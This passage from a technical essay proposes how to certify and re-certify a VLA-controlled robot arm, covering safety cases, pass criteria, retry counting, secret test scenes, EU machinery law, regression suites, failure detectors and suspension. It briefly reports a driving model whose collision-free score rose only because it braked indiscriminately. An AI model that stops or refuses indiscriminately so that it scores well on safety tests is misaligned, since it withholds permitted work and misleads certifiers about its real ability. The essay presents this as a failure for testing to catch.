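The new gripper could lift the bowl used in the tasks when a simple script controlled it, so an inability to grasp the bowl doesn't explain the losses. To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues changed the gripper's appearance and its physical behaviour separately, running 100 episodes for each change. π0.5 succeeded twice when only the appearance changed and 35 times when only the physics changed. GR00T N1.7 succeeded 72 times with the changed appearance and 29 times with the changed physics. A correction that helps one model may therefore do little for another.

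These models had learned the tasks with a single type of robot, and other policies may transfer better. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) used one set of weights on three types of arm. Groups at Hello Robot, UCLA and Ai2 also received the weights and test instructions, and their results broadly matched those in the paper.

Retraining a model for each robot doesn't make the results interchangeable either. Nguyen and colleagues trained five VLA models on 100 demonstrations per task on each of four robots. π0.5 then succeeded in 94% of trials on a two-armed robot, 84% on a Franka arm, 78% on the SO-101 and 0% on the G1 humanoid. The tasks differed between robots, so the robots alone may not explain the gap. The models' rankings on the four robots had a concordance of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

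A pass on one robot model is a reason to try the policy on another, but a certifier can't assume the same success rate. If the manufacturer puts the tote-and-bin policy on a new arm, the laboratories can reuse the scenes, the scoring criteria and the sealed kit, but they have to remeasure the camera tolerances, stopping distances and contact forces and run the full number of trials. They can start by checking for the failures found on the first arm.

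## From test records to a certificate, and what happens after an update

After the physical trials, the certification body has run records, harm tests, a list of failures from the search, and results from several laboratories for the tote-and-bin arm. It still has to decide whether this evidence supports the claim, and what to do when the manufacturer ships new weights a month later. Safety cases and procedures for withdrawing certificates are established practice, but no published scheme appears to apply them to an arm controlled by a VLA model, so most of the rules below are proposals.

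### An argument that links the evidence

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, argues that developers should organise safety evidence around explicit claims instead of reporting benchmark scores alone. A safety case is organised this way. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes the usual way to draw one, Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly developed in 1998. The engineer starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until direct evidence can support each one. The diagram also records context and assumptions, such as "All hazards have been identified".

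The closest precedent for a VLA model comes from driving. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images and user instructions. They listed five functions the system should perform, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they asked what would happen if a function failed, how severe and likely the harm would be, and how well people could control it.

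Conventional hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", in which the car is right to obey an instruction. They wrote two templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions in each situation and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because the same instruction to reverse may be safe or deadly, depending on what is behind the car.

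This pairing also applies to the arm. "Put the tape in the left bin" is a safe instruction until the worker's hand is in the left bin, and an arm that refused every instruction would be safe but useless. The driving situations have to be replaced with stages of handling, such as reaching into the tote, carrying an item over the bins and letting go. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, whereas a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard. A separate sensor and stop circuit can also protect the worker whatever the policy commands, so the most serious claim doesn't have to depend on the model. However, the arm's safety case needs claims about the objects it holds.

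The SimLingo case applies only to a simulator, and Yu and colleagues concentrate on the structure of the argument rather than on how much evidence each claim needs. The pass criteria for a certificate have to specify that amount.

### The safety case for the tote-and-bin arm

The top claim is that the certified configuration does its task at the required rate, and with acceptably low risk to the worker, within its operating limits. It could rest on six smaller claims:

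| Claim | Evidence | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The moving arm does not injure the worker | Stop circuit's failure rate, stopping distances, contact forces under the worst commands | Performance level d, and every measurement within its limit |
| The arm does its task | 473 physical trials, split among three laboratories | At most 36 failures |
| Lesser unsafe events are rare | The same 473 trials | At most one event |
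| The arm keeps dangerous items out of the bins | 59 physical scenes with blunt replicas | No replica carried over a bin |
| The arm still accepts safe instructions | 59 matching scenes with harmless items | At most six failures |
| The arm in use is the one that was tested | Checks of the weights, camera position and light level | Each check pauses the arm when a tester triggers it |

At 95% confidence, 36 failures in 473 trials support a success rate of at least 90%. The 59 clean scenes with replicas support only a claim that the arm makes the dangerous movement in fewer than 5% of such scenes. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 clean scenes.

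Some assumptions remain that no number of trials can settle:

- The hazard analysts thought of every serious hazard.
- Workers reach into the bins but not the tote, as the operating limits state.
- The buyer's mix of items and scenes resembles the mix that the testers drew.
- Every arm that leaves the factory behaves like the few that the laboratories tested.

For each assumption, the safety case should list the person responsible and a sign that the assumption has failed, such as video of a worker reaching into the tote.

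The certifier should also ask a reviewer to look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim despite the evidence. For example, the operating limits allow gloves, and the sensor might detect a dark glove later than a bare hand. If the laboratory measured stopping distances only with a bare dummy hand, its results would not fully support the claim about injuries.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

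Every claim in the table has to hold, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Otherwise a policy with a high success rate could pass despite rough handling, and Fan and colleagues found many policies with both.

The arm passes if the confidence bounds from the 473 trials show that it meets the requirement, and it fails if they show that it doesn't. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

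| Outcome | Task failures | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 to 36 | 0 or 1 |
| Inconclusive | 37 to 58 | 2 to 9 |
| Fail | 59 or more | 10 or more |

The manufacturer gets a certificate only if the arm passes. An arm with an inconclusive result may still be good enough, so the manufacturer can reasonably pay to test the same arm again. After a fail, the manufacturer should change the arm or narrow the limits before another test. These counts cover lesser events such as dropped goods. If the arm injures someone, the certifier should stop the test and investigate, whatever the count.

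A claim can also lack usable evidence, for instance because a log is missing. The certifier can then leave the claim open until the laboratory repeats the test, much as Wang and colleagues mark unverified scores as pending.

A manufacturer can legitimately narrow the limits after a bad result, but it needs to run new trials. Suppose the arm fails 50 of the 473 trials, and 20 of those failures involve two of the 20 item types. If the manufacturer drops both types, about 426 trials remain with 30 failures, and the arm would pass. But two types will always come out worst by luck, even if all 20 are equally hard, so removing them afterwards makes the arm look better than it is.

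### Counting the retries

Every retry gives an arm just below the requirement another chance to pass by luck, and its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts can reach 40%. A certificate that reports only the successful attempt is therefore misleading, even if every number on it is correct.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the attempts in advance, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For the unsafe-event limit of 1%, the first three attempts would need 368, 437 and 505 trials without an event, compared with 299 for a single test. Even honest manufacturers would therefore face a longer first test. A betting test that carries its wealth over from one attempt to the next also keeps the total within 5%.

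Small changes to the model between attempts shouldn't reset the count of attempts, because picking the best of several versions weakens the result much as repeating the test does. The certificate should therefore state how many versions the manufacturer submitted and how many trials were run on them in total. Practice runs in the manufacturer's own laboratory don't need to be counted, as long as the certifier's scenes are new.

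EU law already discourages manufacturers from applying to one notified body after another until one grants a certificate. The manufacturer must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others.

### Open tests, secret tests and compromises

Anyone can repeat a published test and look for mistakes in it. Researchers found the wrong instructions in LIBERO-PRO because they could read the code. If a certifier had kept that benchmark secret, π0.5's developers would have received a score close to zero on some tasks, with no way to discover that the test was at fault. But developers can also train on a published test until the score no longer predicts performance elsewhere, as with CALVIN's fixed block positions.

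Keeping the test scenes secret at first prevents a manufacturer from tuning its model to them, but the protection weakens with use. Each verdict tells the manufacturer something about the scenes, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, which may mean describing the scenes the model failed. It helps to keep some scenes out of every development decision. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) improved driving models over five rounds of training, choosing each version on one set of scenes and reserving a second set in this way. A manufacturer that retrains after seeing the results of a secret test has let that test influence development, even if it never sees a scene.

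A certifier could publish the procedure and keep only the scenes private. Outsiders could then check the scoring code and the instructions to testers, but they would have to trust the certifier about the scenes. The certifier can reduce that trust by publishing a hash of the scene list before the test and the list itself afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the list has not changed and rerun the test. Because those scenes are now public, the next applicant needs new ones.

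Alternatively, the certifier can publish a scene generator and draw new scenes for each test. The generator's seed could come from a public lottery held after the manufacturer has handed over its weights, so that neither side can choose an easy or hard set. Any laboratory can later recreate the scenes from the seed. Training on the generator does no harm if the generator covers the full operating limits, but new seeds can't expose a weakness outside its range.

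If the certifier replaces the test set every year or so, a leak matters for less time. But one year's set may be harder than another's, and then two certificates with the same wording mean different things. Running an old reference policy on both sets would reveal a large difference in difficulty, though it would take hundreds of extra physical trials.

The public generator is the best choice for testing the tote-and-bin arm's task success and less serious unsafe events, because the operating limits for items, poses and light are already numeric ranges. Dangerous items and the ways workers phrase instructions are harder to generate by formula, so they suit a private list that the certifier publishes and replaces after each use.

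### Which evidence an update voids

An update rarely invalidates everything. The certifier can go through the safety case and ask which claims depend on the part that changed.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that usually stands |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Task success, unsafe events, dangerous items, failure alarms | Stop circuit, stopping distance, contact force at a capped speed |
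| Lower precision or new compilation | The same as for new weights, unless tests show equivalent behaviour; all timing | The same as for new weights |
| Camera or its position | Everything that depends on what the policy sees | Hardware tests, if a separate sensor detects people |
| Gripper | Nearly everything, including contact pressure | Fault tests of an unchanged stop circuit |
| Library on the robot | Task results, until recorded inputs give matching actions; timing | Hardware tests |
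| Library in the simulator | Simulated results, until a re-run agrees | Physical trials |

European Union law defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again under the relevant procedure.

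A weight update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, even if the success rate falls sharply. If a buyer fine-tunes the model and the arm starts swinging over the worker's side of the table, requiring a new light curtain, the buyer has probably made a substantial modification.

The rule is stricter for machines with an EU type-examination certificate. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect conformity or the certificate's conditions, and get additional approval for it. The certificate lasts at most five years. A notified body can renew it without new tests only if neither the machine nor the state of the art has changed, which will rarely be true of a VLA robot.

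Partial reassessment has a precedent. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), machines certified under the old directive can get supplementary certificates that cover only AI safety, cyber-safety or both.

### Regression suites and smaller re-tests

A regression suite is a collection of tests that engineers rerun after every change to see whether it broke anything. For the arm, it would contain the scenes from the failure search, the pairs of dangerous and harmless items, and every incident from operation. Most of it can run in simulation overnight.

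The tests should check whether the arm behaved correctly, not whether it repeated its old movements. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared these two approaches for software agents that update their own skills. Tests that required an exact match with earlier outputs did 26.2 points worse on hidden, reworded tests than on the visible ones, while tests of behaviour did 5.8 points worse. The behaviour tests still missed 11% of harmful updates, and the earlier outputs they rely on can be wrong. When the researchers deliberately stored faulty outputs as correct, the suite blocked 31% of correct fixes until they added a way to retire bad tests. A robot test suite with a faulty success checker would have the same problem.

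The tote-and-bin certifier should also compare every update with the version that passed the full test, because small increases in error can add up when each update is compared only with the one before it. In the driving study, Luo and colleagues allowed a new version's error on the original task to be at most 10% above the original model's. Had they allowed 10% over the previous version, five rounds could have raised the error by 61%.

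A suite can reveal a problem, but like the failure search, it can't give a success rate. New weights therefore need new physical trials. There can't be much fewer of these than before, because the number needed depends on the claim, not on how similar the new model is to the old one. Retesting takes less work because the hardware tests and the interlaboratory study don't need repeating.

### A new fine-tune of the same model

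Suppose the certified arm often drops items wrapped in slippery film. The manufacturer collects 200 new demonstrations with such items and fine-tunes the model on them. The robot, cameras and software stay the same.

*Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) suggests what to check after an update. It describes the winning entry in a robot competition, whose developers revised demonstrations to fix particular failures. Some early versions got better at grasping an object by its body but worse at grasping it by its cap. Another version, trained without the older demonstrations, did worse on a reserve set, and the developers rejected it. They checked each instruction separately even when the overall score had improved.

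Fine-tuning can also make a policy brittle in unfamiliar scenes. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports that policies fine-tuned on one task tended either to complete it or to fail outright. Merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning produced a policy that recovered from mistakes more often but sometimes retried a grasp until time ran out.

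The manufacturer first runs the regression suite. Success with film-wrapped items rises from 71% to 90%, but success with rolls of tape falls from 96% to 84%. The manufacturer adds the older tape demonstrations to the training data, retrains the model, and reruns the suite, and the tape result recovers. These runs don't count as certification attempts because the certifier has not yet drawn any scenes.

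The certifier then repeats the scenes with dangerous items, because the new demonstrations show only harmless work and the model may no longer refuse dangerous tasks. The matching harmless scenes are just as important, because they show whether the model stops only when it should. When Luo and colleagues left out training scenes without pedestrians, the share of driving scenarios without a collision rose to 94.4%, compared with 76.5% for the better of their two VLA models trained with those scenes, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. Similarly, an arm that learned to freeze near anything shiny would also score well in a test with only box cutters.

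Finally, the three laboratories split 473 new trials among them. The arm fails 24 times and has one unsafe event, so it passes. These trials and the 118 paired scenes take about 20 hours of robot time in total. The certifier adds the new hash to the certificate, and the old entry still covers arms that keep the old weights. A manufacturer that updates every week would probably find this too slow and might prefer to group its changes into a few releases a year.

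### Failure alarms during operation

A robot in use can watch for its own failures. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads a VLA model's internal features while the robot works. The researchers noticed that these features moved into a similar region during failures on different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed episodes to turn the features into a failure score, and the detector raises an alarm at time t if the score exceeds

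δ_t = μ_t + h_t

where μ_t is the average score of successful episodes at that time and h_t is a margin. The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successes to limit false alarms to a chosen rate α. At α = 5%, the tote-and-bin arm would have up to about six false alarms an hour, roughly as many as its actual failures.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of failures the detector misses. On simulated tasks not seen in training, the best version gave a failed episode a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for calling a worker over but far too weak for a safety function.

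The guarantee also assumes that new episodes resemble those used to set the threshold. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector on a real arm with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. For π0, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.41. Calling every episode a failure scored 0.73, presumably because most episodes failed. Training and calibrating the detector on varied scenes and rewordings raised its score to 0.54. For a second model, π0-FAST, the same changes raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

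The manufacturer should therefore calibrate the detector on scenes from across the operating limits, and again after every change of weights. A rise in false alarms, for example from 5% to 15% of successful episodes, probably means that conditions have drifted away from those in the calibration scenes, and someone should check the camera, the lighting and the goods.

### Incident records and suspension

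At 120 episodes an hour, the arm completes more episodes in one eight-hour shift than in all its certification trials, and the manufacturer should use that evidence. The arm should save the images, instruction, commands and software version for each protective stop, dropped item, contact or near miss. European Union law already requires part of this record, a log of safety software versions kept for five years after each upload. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must also bring the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) into machinery law.

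If sensors count every unsafe event, a betting test can show when the rate of unsafe events has risen above 1%. With a suitable stake, each unsafe event triples the test's wealth and each safe episode multiplies it by about 0.98. The threshold for 95% confidence is a wealth of 20. If the rate has risen to 3%, the test will typically reach that threshold within a few hundred episodes, or two to three hours of work.

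A certificate for the arm could list these grounds for suspension:

- The arm injures someone, or a protective stop fails.
- The count of unsafe events crosses the agreed limit.
- The weights, camera position or another certified part has changed without approval.
- An assumption in the safety case turns out to be false, for example because an incident reveals a hazard that the analysts missed.
- Someone finds an error in the original test that could have changed the verdict.

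Authorities can act independently of the certifier. If they find that a machine presents a risk, they can require the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it, even if it meets every legal requirement. When a notified body withdraws a type-examination certificate after a review, the manufacturer must stop placing that machine on the market.

A suspension over the policy's behaviour should cover every arm running the same weights, because copies of a network share its mistakes. A worn gripper, by contrast, may affect only one arm. To lift the suspension, the manufacturer submits the corrected version as an update, and the certifier adds the scene of the incident to the regression suite.
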